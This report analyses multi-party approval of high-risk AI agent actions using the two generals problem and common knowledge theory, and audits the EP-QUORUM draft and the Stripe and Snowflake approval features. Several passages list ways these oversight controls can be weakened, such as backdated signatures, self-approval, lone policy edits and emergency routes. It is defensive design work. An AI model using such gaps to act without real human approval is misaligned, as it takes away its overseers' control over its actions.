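# Joint Approval of High-Risk AI Actions: Common Knowledge and Unreliable Channels

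## Joint approval of AI actions and the two generals problem

Joint approval is a rule that an action may go ahead only after two or more parties have consented to it. Its best-known form, the two-person rule, stops anyone, however senior, from causing the action alone. It governs the release of nuclear weapons and large movements of treasury funds. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a version for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with real credentials and equipment. If an agent malfunctions or an attacker takes it over, it still can't act without two people's consent, and an attacker who corrupts one of those people still needs the other.

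Most schemes are variations on this. Threshold approval requires any k of n listed approvers, in any order, such as two of three officers (k = 2, n = 3). Ordered approval requires the approvers to sign in a fixed sequence, such as the engineer, then the shift manager, then the safety inspector. Designers often add an approval window, within which all the required approvals must arrive. They usually also want the scheme to be fail-closed, meaning that the action does not go ahead if evidence is missing or doubtful.

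The AI agent requests an action, and the approvers, who may be people or other systems, consent or don't. If they consent, either an executor or a set of actuators carries the action out. An executor is a single component that checks the approvals and then performs the whole action. Actuators are separate components that each perform a part of it. Policy documents tend to focus on who the approvers are and how many there should be, rather than on what happens after they approve. For the problem in this report, the choice between an executor and actuators matters at least as much.

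### Two published rules

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for one narrow use of AI, remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance from features such as their faces. The rule is in the fifth paragraph of Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the organisation using such a system may not act or decide on the basis of an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

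The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, make the rule easier to meet. The two people can come from the same organisation, one of them can be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. In the terms above, this is threshold approval with k = 2. Article 14(5) doesn't require the two people to act in a particular order, within a set time of each other, or simultaneously.

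The rule will apply to this class of high-risk system from 2 December 2027, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rule only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

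AI laboratories have also adopted joint approval for themselves. The clearest published case is in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. One measure protects the model's weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to run the model without its safeguards. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The company had published a plan for such a control in October 2024, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote its wider safety policy in February 2026, so the control may have changed since the May 2025 description.

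Someone auditing a rule like this should check how it counts people and what it is meant to prevent. In Anthropic's scheme the requester is one of the two parties, so only one other person has to agree. A rule that requires two approvers besides the requester is stricter but can have the same name. Anthropic presents two-party control as a way to make the compromise of any single account less likely to expose the weights. The same document puts "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, and defines them to include anyone who can request time-limited access to the systems that process the weights. The control may well hinder such a person, but the company did not commit to stopping them.

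The first rule covers people deciding whether to rely on an AI system's output, and the second covers people asking for access to an AI system. Neither is quite the case of an AI agent asking permission to act, but the structure is the same in that a request needs several consents and something must not happen until all of them are given.

### A grid with one server, or with two stations

Suppose an AI agent runs a regional power grid and asks to take a transmission line out of service, which means opening a circuit breaker at each end. Two of three duty officers must sign the request to approve it.

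In version one, the executor is a single control server. It collects the signatures and opens the breakers once it holds two valid ones. If a signature is lost in transit, the server waits and the line stays in service, which may be inconvenient but breaks nothing.

Version two has no such server. The actuators are two stations, one at the west end of the line and one at the east, and each opens its own breaker based on the messages that have reached it. Opening one breaker while the other stays shut damages equipment, so there are two safe outcomes (both open or both stay shut) and two harmful ones. Two of the three officers must still approve, and the two versions differ only in what happens after they sign.

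The messages travel over one of two kinds of channel. The first, a lossy channel, loses each message with probability 10 percent, independently of the others, and the sender doesn't find out. The second loses nothing, but each message arrives either immediately or after 2 seconds, and the sender can't tell which. An engineer would prefer the second channel and might reasonably expect it to remove the difficulty in version two.

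### The two generals

Version two has the same structure as a computer science puzzle called the coordinated attack problem, or two generals problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) credits it to Jim Gray, who described it in 1978.

Two divisions of an army camp on hilltops on either side of a valley, with the enemy between them. They win if both attack at once, but the enemy will defeat either division if it attacks alone. The generals have not agreed on a plan in advance, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip normally takes an hour, but the messenger might get lost in the dark, or the enemy might capture him. On this night, he gets through every time.

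General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and B receives it an hour later. A can't safely attack yet, because for all A knows the messenger may have been captured, in which case B has heard nothing and will stay in camp. B understands this and sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, which A receives. But B can't tell whether it arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. So A acknowledges the acknowledgement, which puts A in the position B was just in. Whoever sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, and the other general knows that.

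Every message in this story arrives, but the generals still can't coordinate because each has to allow for the possibility that a message was lost. So an operator can't rule out the problem by producing a log in which every message arrived.

### Knowing, and knowing that others know

To say exactly what the generals lack, Halpern and Moses define knowledge by what a party can't rule out. A run is one complete possible history of a system, including which messages arrive and when. At any moment in a run, each party has observed only the information it started with, the messages it has sent and received, and the readings of its clock if it has one. A party *knows* a fact if the fact holds at every moment, in every possible run, that the party can't distinguish from the present one. This technical sense of the word applies to a circuit-breaker controller as well as to a general. Nobody can know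 something false in this sense, because the actual moment is always one that the party can't rule out.

In version one of the grid, a server that has verified an officer's signature knows that the officer signed, provided that no possible run contains a valid signature the officer didn't make. The officer, who sent the signature over the lossy channel, doesn't know whether the server has it, because the officer can't distinguish a run in which it arrived from one in which the channel lost it. Whoever analyses the scheme decides which runs count as possible. If they include runs with stolen keys, the server no longer knows that the officer signed, only that somebody with the key did.

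Groups need more than this. A group has *mutual knowledge of level 1* of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, level 2 when everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Writing $E\varphi$ for "everyone knows $\varphi$",

$$E^{1}\varphi = E\varphi, \qquad E^{k+1}\varphi = E\,E^{k}\varphi.$$

Halpern and Moses illustrate the levels with a puzzle about children who have been playing in the mud. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Every child sees at least one muddy forehead, so the group has level 1 for the fact "at least one forehead is muddy". But Alice doesn't know whether she is muddy. If she weren't, Bob would see only clean foreheads, so she doesn't know that Bob knows the fact, and the group doesn't have level 2.

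A fact is *common knowledge* when mutual knowledge of it holds at every finite level:

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^{2}\varphi \wedge E^{3}\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

In the puzzle, the children's father creates common knowledge by announcing in front of them all that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. Alice and Bob both knew that already, but the announcement lets them work out something new. He asks whether anyone can prove they are muddy, and both say no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes. So she must be muddy, and when the father asks again, she says so. Bob reasons the same way. Telling each child privately would not have helped, because Alice could not have been sure that Bob had heard it too. The same difference matters when designing approvals, where each party can be told separately that an action has been approved,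 or all can be told in a way that lets each see that the others have been told.

These claims can be checked without nesting one "knows that" inside another. Two situations are linked if some member of the group can't tell them apart. Level k holds exactly when the fact is true in every situation within k links of the actual one, and common knowledge holds when the fact is true in every situation that any finite chain of links can reach. When Alice and Bob are both muddy, one link (Alice's) leads to the situation where only Bob is muddy, and a second (Bob's) leads from there to the one where nobody is. The fact is false in that situation, which is two links away, so level 1 holds but level 2 doesn't. The public announcement rules that situation out, so no chain leads to one where the fact is false.

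Some facts are common knowledge because they hold in every possible run, so no chain of links can lead to a run where they are false. Halpern and Moses give the example of information that engineers put into the processors before they join the system. In the grid, the rule that two of three officers must sign can be common knowledge between the stations if every possible run begins with it installed at both ends. Whether two officers have signed *today* varies between runs, so the stations have to learn it from messages.

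The generals' messages do make progress, one level at a time. Take the fact that General A has proposed an attack at dawn.

| Messages delivered | What the latest delivery adds | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; only A knows of the proposal | none |
| 1 | B knows of the proposal | 1 |
| 2 | A knows that B knows | 2 |
| 3 | B knows that A knows that B knows | 3 |

(Level 2 also requires B to know that A knows of the proposal, but B knows this from the start because A wrote it.) The stations in version two move up through the same levels if the west station collects two signatures, tells the east station, and waits for a reply. After twelve delivered messages, they reach level 12. Common knowledge requires every level, and Halpern and Moses proved that parties can't create it by communicating if their messages may fail to arrive.

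### From processors to approvers

The theorem is about distributed computer systems. Halpern and Moses model a finite collection of processors that send one another messages over a network, with each processor's actions depending only on its own history. Applying the theorem to the approval of AI actions has to be justified in each case.

The two generals model fits the two grid stations easily because they are processors on a network. It is harder to apply to human officers, who may also telephone a colleague or look across the control room, and the analysis has to count those as observations too. Two officers who watch each other sign at the same desk are closer to the children hearing their father in the muddy children puzzle than to the generals, so a lossy channel would be the wrong model for them.

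People also reason imperfectly, whereas the model assumes that a party knows everything that follows from what it has observed. This assumption doesn't undermine results about what approvers can't know, because no amount of reasoning lets an officer work out a fact that doesn't follow from anything they have seen. It does make results about what approvers can know less reliable, since an officer may still fail to draw the right conclusion when a scheme puts enough information on their screen to settle the matter.

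## Why acting at the same moment requires common knowledge

Halpern and Moses proved that under every correct protocol, the generals need common knowledge before attacking. The story of the generals makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because it follows only one exchange of acknowledgements and leaves open whether a cleverer exchange could work without common knowledge.

### The model

Halpern and Moses treat a system as the set of its possible runs, and call the moment $t$ in run $r$ a *point*, written $(r,t)$. A party's *local history* at a point is everything it has observed by then, and a *protocol* determines what the party does given that history. $K_i\varphi$ means that party $i$ knows $\varphi$.

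In these terms, a link joins two points if some party has the same local history at both, and $C\varphi$ holds when no chain of links leads to a point where $\varphi$ is false. Common knowledge also satisfies an equation, which Halpern and Moses call the fixed point axiom:

$$C\varphi \leftrightarrow E(\varphi \wedge C\varphi)$$

$\varphi$ is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows that $\varphi$ is true and that it is common knowledge. This condition refers to itself, and it doesn't define common knowledge on its own, because other statements also solve $X \leftrightarrow E(\varphi \wedge X)$, including one that is never true. Common knowledge is the *greatest* solution, the one that all the others imply. The equation is arguably closer to how people come to have common knowledge than the infinite list of levels is. When the father tells the children that there is mud on at least one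 forehead, they enter a situation in which every child knows that there is mud and knows that they are all in that situation, rather than learning the levels one at a time.

The proof about the generals also uses the *induction rule*. If $\varphi$ implies $E(\varphi \wedge \psi)$ at every point of the system, then $\varphi$ implies $C\psi$ at every point. This holds because everyone knows $\varphi$ and $\psi$ at any point where $\varphi$ is true, so both are true at the other end of every link from that point. Since $\varphi$ is true there, the same reasoning applies to the next link, and to each one after it. No chain from the original point reaches a point where $\psi$ is false, which is what common knowledge of $\psi$ means. In the special case where $\psi$ is $\varphi$ itself, a fact that everyone knows whenever it is true is common knowledge whenever it is true.

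### Generals who attack have common knowledge that they are attacking

A protocol for the generals is correct if neither ever attacks unless the other attacks at the same time. Halpern and Moses show in Proposition 4 that under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Let $\psi$ be "both generals are attacking".

1. Take any point where $\psi$ is true, and any second point at which General A has the same local history.
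2. A's protocol determines A's action from that history, so A attacks at the second point too.
3. The protocol is correct, so B also attacks at the second point, and $\psi$ is true there.
4. The second point could have been any that A can't distinguish from the first, so A knows $\psi$. The same argument works for B. So $\psi$ implies $E\psi$ at every point.
5. By the induction rule, $\psi$ implies $C\psi$ at every point.

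The proof doesn't depend on the channel, so generals with a perfect telephone line need common knowledge just as much as generals who send messengers through a valley full of enemies. The channel affects only whether they can get common knowledge.

### What one party must know, all must know

In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) reached a more general result by starting with a single party. In one of his examples, a cash machine may pay only customers with good credit. Alice has plenty of money, but the machine refuses her because it can't contact the bank today. The bank's rule is about Alice's account and doesn't mention what the machine knows. But if the machine paid her anyway, it would also pay a customer without good credit in another possible run that looks the same to it, breaking the rule.

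A party's local state is the information it can use to decide what to do, which may be less than its full history. Moses calls an action *conscious* for a party if the party's local state determines whether it performs the action. The term doesn't imply awareness, and even a simple program can perform conscious actions. A fact is a *necessary condition* for an action if the fact is true at every point where the party performs the action.

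By the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem (Theorem 3.1), if $\psi$ is a necessary condition for a conscious action by party $i$, then so is $K_i\psi$. Suppose that $i$ acts at some point without knowing $\psi$. Then $\psi$ is false at some point where $i$ has the same local state. Since the action is conscious, $i$ acts there too, which contradicts $\psi$ being a necessary condition.

Moses defines simultaneous action for groups in the same terms. Let each party $i$ in a group have an action $\alpha_i$. The actions are simultaneous if, for every pair of parties $i$ and $j$, "$i$ is performing $\alpha_i$" is a necessary condition for $j$ to perform $\alpha_j$. This must hold in every possible run, so two breakers that open together in one run don't act simultaneously in this sense if one of them opens alone in another.

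The second theorem (4.3) is about simultaneous actions that are all conscious. If $\psi$ is a necessary condition for any one of them, then $C\psi$ is a necessary condition for every one of them. The proof alternates two steps:

- Whatever is necessary for one party's action is necessary for every other party's, because no party acts without the rest.
- Whatever is necessary for a party's action, that party must know, by the first theorem.

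Each repetition adds another "knows that", for any sequence of parties, so every finite level must hold.

This also means that when actuators must act simultaneously, a safety condition on one of them has to be common knowledge among all of them before any can act. This is easy to miss when auditing a design. Suppose the east station's breaker may open only after a repair crew has left the yard. The rule has nothing to do with the west station, but if both breakers must open simultaneously, the west station can't open its breaker until it is common knowledge between the stations that the crew has left.

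### The first three levels in the grid

In version two of the grid, let $\psi$ be "two of the three officers have signed", and write $K_w$ and $K_e$ for what the west and east stations know. The specification requires that neither breaker opens unless $\psi$ is true, and that neither opens unless the other opens at the same moment. Suppose a design meets this specification and the breakers open.

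For level 1, $\psi$ is a necessary condition for each opening, so each station must know it:

$$K_w\psi \quad\text{and}\quad K_e\psi$$

A station that opened its breaker without this knowledge would also do so in some run where only one officer had signed.

For level 2, the east station never opens its breaker without $K_e\psi$, and the west never opens without the east. So $K_e\psi$ is a necessary condition for the west's opening as well, and the west must know it. The same reasoning applies the other way round:

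$$K_wK_e\psi \quad\text{and}\quad K_eK_w\psi$$

(Level 2 also includes $K_wK_w\psi$ and $K_eK_e\psi$, but these add no requirement, since in this model a party that knows something knows that it knows it.) To see what goes wrong without level 2, suppose the west station collects the signatures, sends the message "open at noon", and opens its breaker at noon whatever happens. If the channel loses that message, the west opens alone.

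Level 3 repeats the step. $K_wK_e\psi$ is necessary for the west's opening, so it is necessary for the east's, and the east must know it:

$$K_eK_wK_e\psi \quad\text{and}\quad K_wK_eK_w\psi$$

Suppose the designer tries to fix the previous fault by making the west station wait for a reply before it opens. The east station opens at noon if it has sent that reply. The east then knows $\psi$ and knows that the west knows it. But if the channel loses the reply, the west stays shut and the east opens alone, which is the same fault at the other station.

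### Why no finite level is enough

In the muddy children puzzle, a finite level of mutual knowledge is enough. If $k$ children are muddy, level $k$ allows them to work out that they are. The stations need common knowledge to act at the same moment, and they cannot get it from any finite number of delivered messages, such as twelve.

Suppose that they do, and that both breakers open at level 12. The sender of the twelfth message can't distinguish this run from one in which the channel lost that message, which gives the first link of a chain. In that second run, the sender of the eleventh message can't tell whether the eleventh arrived, which gives the second link. After twelve links, we reach a run in which even the west station's first message failed to arrive. The thirteenth link connects that run to one in which the officers never signed, because the east station can't distinguish the two.

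Both breakers open at the start of this chain. At every link, one station has the same local history at both ends, so it opens its breaker at both ends, and the other station must open its breaker too. Both breakers therefore open in the last run, where nobody has approved anything. More generally, for any $k$, if the stations act with level $k$ but not level $k+1$, some chain of $k+1$ links leads to a point where they act without approval.

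Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) argue in *Common knowledge revisited* that the difficulty of reaching common knowledge doesn't come from defining it with an infinite list. They cite a result of Fischer and Immerman that if each party has only finitely many possible local states, as any real controller does, common knowledge is the same as level $k$ for some large enough $k$. This doesn't help the designer, because reaching that level is exactly as hard as reaching common knowledge, intuitively because $k$ is too high for the parties to count to.

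### Why everyone must acquire it at the same instant

Messages usually inform one party at a time. Common knowledge can't arise like that, and Lemma 2 of Halpern and Moses shows why. At any point, the following three statements are either all true or all false:

1. $\varphi$ is common knowledge in the group.
2. Every member knows that $\varphi$ is true and that it is common knowledge.
3. Some member knows that $\varphi$ is true and that it is common knowledge.

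Statement 2 follows from statement 1 by the fixed point axiom, and statement 3 follows trivially from statement 2. Statement 1 follows from statement 3 because nobody can know something false.

The west station can never know that the approval is common knowledge before the east station does. Suppose $\varphi$ is not common knowledge at time $t$ but is at time $t+1$. Every member then knows at $t+1$ that $\varphi$ is common knowledge. A member whose local history was the same at both times would also have known this at $t$, which is impossible because it was false then. Every member's local history must therefore change in that one step.

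Common knowledge can also serve as a trigger for simultaneous action. Moses discusses the firing squad problem, in which a "go" message reaches any one member of a group and all of them must then fire together. By his theorem, they can't fire until it is common knowledge that somebody has received the message. They all acquire this common knowledge at the same moment, so if each fires as soon as it is acquired, they fire together. No correct protocol using the same communication can make them fire earlier.

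The converse also holds. Fagin and colleagues proved that if local events, one for each party, always happen together, then whenever they occur, it is common knowledge that they are occurring. The ticks of a shared clock that every site registers at the same time are one example. A designer who wants simultaneous action therefore needs an event that already happens to all the actuators at once.

### Which assumptions a design can relax

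The argument assumes that each party's local history determines its action, that no party ever acts unless the others act at the same moment, and that the specification allows no exceptions. It also takes the protocol as given. Whether people who choose for themselves need common knowledge to cooperate is a separate and disputed question.

Giving up the first assumption gains little. A station could toss a coin, but Halpern and Moses point out that the result then becomes part of its local history, which again determines what it does. Randomness is a more practical issue for AI agents built on large language models, which can respond differently to the same input. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that coordination rules that assume deterministic behaviour have to be reinterpreted "in expectation" for such agents. But if two agents independently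 choose at random whether to open a breaker, one is more likely to act without the other. Moses similarly points out that no protocol can make two parties act simultaneously if one party's action doesn't guarantee that the other gets a turn to act at that moment. If a language model controls an actuator, a designer would do better to put a deterministic program between them.

The second assumption is easier to relax, for example by exempting parties that have broken down. Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, studies groups whose working members must all decide on the same value in the same round, although other members may be faulty. He suggests the actuators of an aircraft or a car as an application. A party may not know whether it is faulty, so the requirement changes from knowing $\varphi$ to knowing "if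 I am working properly, then $\varphi$". A version of the theorem still holds among the working parties, so they still need something very like common knowledge. The exemption would also be wrong for the grid, because opening one breaker while the other is stuck shut damages the equipment whoever is at fault.

A bigger change is to stop requiring the parties to act at the same moment. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, describe a general who can't defeat an enemy alone and has to move on before a second general arrives. She sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to explain them. The next morning she receives a false report that the second general has been captured. He arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks. The plan works, although the two generals never both believed at the same time that it would. Each needed to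 believe, *when acting*, that the other would play their part, that the other would believe the same when acting, and so on. Friedenberg and Halpern call this action-stamped common belief, and note that ordinary common belief is still necessary if the actions have to be simultaneous.

Actions that only have to happen in a fixed order require less than common knowledge. Moses proved that the third party in a sequence must know that the second knows that the first knows the precondition holds, provided that the precondition stays true and the parties remember what they have done. The parties can build up this finite amount of knowledge by passing a message from one to the next.

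Relaxing the third assumption has the largest effect. In an example from *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020), the channel loses each message with probability 10 percent, as in the grid. When Alice wants to fire, she sends Bob two messages and fires at a set time regardless. Bob fires at that time if he has received at least one of them. Both messages are lost with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so when Alice fires, there is a 99 percent chance that Bob fires with her. Bob also sends a reply saying whether he will fire. Alice sometimes receives a "No" and fires anyway, knowing that she is alone. If the specification requires only 95 percent, this protocol meets it even though Alice sometimes lacks level 1, let alone common knowledge.

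Finite levels of knowledge are also useful when the specification tolerates some risk. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) analyse a randomised protocol by Varghese and Lynch in which the probability of disagreement is at most $1/R$ after $R$ rounds of messages. They show that the number each party tracks in this protocol corresponds to a finite level of knowledge. More rounds reduce the risk here, whereas extra messages do not help under a specification that allows no exceptions.

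### The test for a specification

A single plan can include some acts that need common knowledge and others that don't. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) describes two generals who want to attack at sundown and each need at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, but both can recognise sundown. The first starts preparing when she sends the emissary, and the second when he arrives. They don't yet have common knowledge in the ordinary sense, but they don't need it to prepare, because one may start before the other. They do need it to attack, because they must attack together, and by sundown they have common knowledge that conditions are good.

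The test therefore has to be applied separately to each act, by checking whether the specification forbids one party's act unless the others act at the same moment. In version two of the grid, no station may open its breaker unless the others open theirs at the same moment, so the stations need common knowledge of the approval and of every other precondition. The specification sets no such condition on the officers' signatures, which can arrive minutes apart.

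## Approvals collected by a single executor

In version one of the grid, the specification restricts only the control server, which may not open the breakers unless two of the three officers have approved that exact action. By the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem, the server must know that two have approved when it opens the breakers. An officer can sign without knowing who the other officers are, whether any of them has signed, or whether her own signature arrived.

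Most joint approval works like this, and both the AI Act's rule and Anthropic's can.

Halpern and Moses describe two states of group knowledge that are weaker than "everyone knows". A group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact, written $D\varphi$, if somebody who knew everything its members know would know the fact. $S\varphi$ means that at least one member actually knows it. Together with the levels of mutual knowledge, these form a ladder:

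$$C\varphi \Rightarrow \cdots \Rightarrow E^{2}\varphi \Rightarrow E\varphi \Rightarrow S\varphi \Rightarrow D\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$$

Suppose two officers have signed and the channel has lost both signatures. Each officer knows only about their own signature, so the group has distributed knowledge that two officers approved, but no member knows it. When the officers resend and both signatures reach the server, the server knows. Halpern and Moses call this kind of step *fact discovery*. Their example is detecting a deadlock, in which several processes are each waiting for another and none has information about the whole cycle. *Fact publication* means making a fact common knowledge, as when a network adopts a new communication convention.

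Version one needs only discovery, because the approval has to reach one server. Over a lossy channel, this succeeds once enough messages arrive. Version two needs publication between the stations, which never succeeds over such a channel.

All this depends on the executor being a single component. Halpern and Moses note that the whole ladder collapses into a single level when processors share a memory and base their knowledge on its contents, so two programs reading the same memory don't have the generals' problem. But if the server sends an "open" command over a network to a controller at each end of the line, those controllers are actuators. The network can lose one command, and then only one breaker opens, however many officers signed. Version one assumes that the server always operates both breakers or neither. An auditor should check this assumption in any design described as having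 a single executor. It is easier to satisfy when the action is one step in one system, such as issuing a refund or granting a credential.

### EP-QUORUM as a worked design

EP-QUORUM is a detailed design of this kind for AI agents. Schrock published version 04 on 6 September 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a type of working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is one individual's draft and has no official status as a standard. It expires on 10 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. It is useful here because it specifies every check and because version 04 corrects an instructive mistake in earlier versions.

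Each action has a policy. For the grid, it would contain:

- the mode, which is threshold rather than ordered
- the number of approvals required, which is two
- a roster of the three officers, each listed with a role
- a rule that the approvers must be different people, which applies by default
- an approval window, which is 900 seconds by default

An officer approves an action by using a key held on their own device to sign a document called a context. According to *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the companion draft that defines these signatures, the context includes a policy reference, a single-use number, a validity period, and a hash of the action. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice different data give different hashes. A signature for taking one line out of service therefore can't be used for another line.

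Before acting, the executor performs a set of checks that Schrock calls the quorum gate. Each check rules out a run in which the server holds what looks like approval but two officers have not approved.

| Check | What could otherwise pass as approval |
|---|---|
| Every signature is valid | A forged signature |
| Every signature covers this action's hash | Approval of a different line's outage |
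| Every signer is on the roster in the right role | The signature of an employee with no say in the matter |
| No person counts twice, and the requester doesn't count | One officer signing twice |
| No key counts twice | One device registered under two officers' names |
| Enough signers remain | One officer's approval |
| The signing times fit the window | A new signature added to one left over from yesterday |

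The gate is fail-closed, so it returns "not satisfied" if a check fails, the policy is malformed, or the executor meets a condition it doesn't recognise. A single invalid signature fails the whole set, even when the others would have been enough. To prevent this, the service that collects the signatures checks each one as it comes in and leaves out any that fail. The executor then runs the whole gate again because it does not trust the collector.

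The policy must come from an authenticated source separate from the bundle of signatures. Otherwise an attacker could submit two valid signatures along with a policy that lists the attacker's own keys.

With these inputs, the executor can work out whether the gate is satisfied without contacting anyone. A satisfied gate shows that two different registered keys signed this action under this policy, but not that two people read the request. Schrock states that the scheme can't stop the required number of approvers from colluding, or stop one person who has registered under two identities from approving twice. The organisation may also have other conditions that must be met before the action goes ahead.

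The gate checks the window by comparing times written in the signed contexts, and a signer or the collecting service could backdate those times. The executor therefore has to enforce expiry separately, using a clock it trusts.

The gate also can't detect whether an approval has already been used. Signatures that were valid on Monday still pass on Tuesday, after the repair crew has put the line back into service. Schrock therefore requires the executor to use up each approval when acting on it, so that each works at most once. This requires a record of past use, which the executor must check and update in one indivisible step.

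Splitting a secret key among several people is different from joint approval, though it can look similar. If any two of three officers can combine their shares to rebuild a key that opens the breakers, a rebuilt key shows only that somebody combined two shares, not that two people approved this action. Schrock forbids implementers to describe it as proof of such approval.

### Two products in use

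Two companies already sell simpler versions. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, when software using an access key tagged for AI agents tries to issue a refund, make a payout or convert currency, Stripe by default holds the action and asks a reviewer to approve it. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* describes approval for sensitive changes to a company's data platform, such as turning off multi-factor authentication or changing the guardrails on Snowflake's AI features.

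| | Schrock (EP-QUORUM) | Stripe | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The number in the policy, not counting the requester by default | One reviewer other than the requester | Two listed approvers by default, possibly including the requester |
| Time allowed | 900 seconds between the first signature and any later one, by default | 14 days | 3 days by default, then 3 more to carry out the action |
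| What happens after approval | The executor runs the gate and acts | Stripe completes the action automatically | The requester must run the same command again |

These rules can require fewer people than their names suggest. On a Stripe account with only one team member, the agent's key counts as a separate party from the administrator, so "two-party approval" can mean one AI agent and one human. The agent still can't act alone. Snowflake counts the requester's own approval by default if the requester is on the list, so a minimum of two approvals can require only one other person. An administrator can also lower the minimum to one, and a listed requester would then need nobody else if self-approval is left on. Snowflake recommends a minimum of two for this reason. It doesn't let software accounts approve requests.

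The products also differ in whether changes to the approval rules themselves need approval. Snowflake requires this in every policy, so a single administrator can't switch the control off. Stripe makes it optional. An auditor should treat its absence as a serious gap, because anyone who can edit the policy alone can change it so that their own approval is enough.

A lost message has different effects in the two systems. Once a reviewer's approval reaches Stripe, the action needs no further messages. Snowflake notifies the requester, who must then run the command again within three days. If the notification is lost and the requester doesn't check, the approval expires. Snowflake's extra step gives the requester a last chance to reconsider, but it can also delay the action.

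### What lost messages cost

Suppose all three officers in the grid receive the request and sign it, and each sends one message to the server. Each message arrives with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The server has enough signatures if exactly two arrive, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

$$3(0.9)^2(0.1) + (0.9)^3 = 0.243 + 0.729 = 0.972$$

An officer can't tell whether a signature arrived, so the simplest remedy is for everyone to send theirs twice. The channel loses both copies with probability 0.01, so each officer's signature now arrives with probability 0.99:

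$$3(0.99)^2(0.01) + (0.99)^3 \approx 0.9997$$

For any threshold rule, if each approver's signature arrives with probability $p$,

$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ of } n \text{ arrive}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

| Rule | One attempt | One resend each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.81 | 0.9801 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.972 | 0.9997 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.9963 | 0.999996 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.729 | 0.9703 |

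A spare approver helps a lot, but a longer roster also gives an attacker more pairs of officers to corrupt, with three under a 2-of-3 rule and six under a 2-of-4 rule.

These figures leave out the server's request to each officer. If the request travels over the same channel, an officer's approval needs two successful messages and gets through with probability 0.81. The 2-of-3 rule then succeeds at the first attempt with probability 0.905, or 0.9988 if the server and officers send every message twice. The assumption that losses are independent matters even more, because resending helps against occasional random losses but not against a cut cable. The calculation also assumes that every officer is awake and willing to sign, and officers who aren't may well cause more delay than the network.

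Resending an approval is harmless because the gate counts each officer once and the record of used approvals prevents a second execution. The resent copy keeps its original signing time, so under EP-QUORUM it still fits the 900-second window, although it will eventually expire.

In every row of the table, the probability that loss alone causes an unapproved action is zero. A lossy channel can drop signatures but can't create them, so the server can only undercount. When it does, the line stays in service until more signatures arrive or the officers start again. This holds only if every message adds evidence. If an officer withdraws an approval and that message is lost, the server still has a signature it should no longer act on.

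Waiting for a second signature could also be more dangerous than acting, for example if the agent wants to take a line out of service because the line is about to start a fire. In an emergency, Snowflake lets its support staff intervene after a formal request. An emergency route like this is a second approval rule for the same action. An auditor should examine it as closely as the main rule, because an attacker will prefer whichever is easier.

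### Ordered approval and nested knowledge

Now suppose the engineer must sign before the shift manager, and the shift manager before the safety inspector. The officers' actions depend on one another in this case, so they need some knowledge about one another, but only a finite amount.

Moses calls a sequence of actions *ordered* if no party acts unless the party before it has already acted. Let $\psi$ be a fact that must be true when the engineer signs and that stays true afterwards, such as "the agent has submitted this exact request". For conscious actions by parties that remember having acted, his Theorem 5.3 states that when party $j$ in the sequence acts, it must be true that

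$$K_jK_{j-1}\cdots K_1\psi$$

For the inspector, this is $K_iK_mK_e\psi$: the inspector knows that the manager knows that the engineer knows that the agent submitted the request.

The proof takes the signers in order. The engineer may sign only if $\psi$ is true, so the engineer must know $\psi$. The manager may sign only after the engineer has, so the manager must know that the engineer signed, and therefore that the engineer knows $\psi$. Likewise, the inspector must know that the manager signed, and therefore that the manager knows that the engineer knows $\psi$. The argument stops there because nobody has to sign after the inspector, whereas it never stops for two breakers that must open together.

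This condition is necessary but not always sufficient. The manager may have seen the engineer's signature but not yet signed, so an inspector who knows only that the manager has seen it should still wait.

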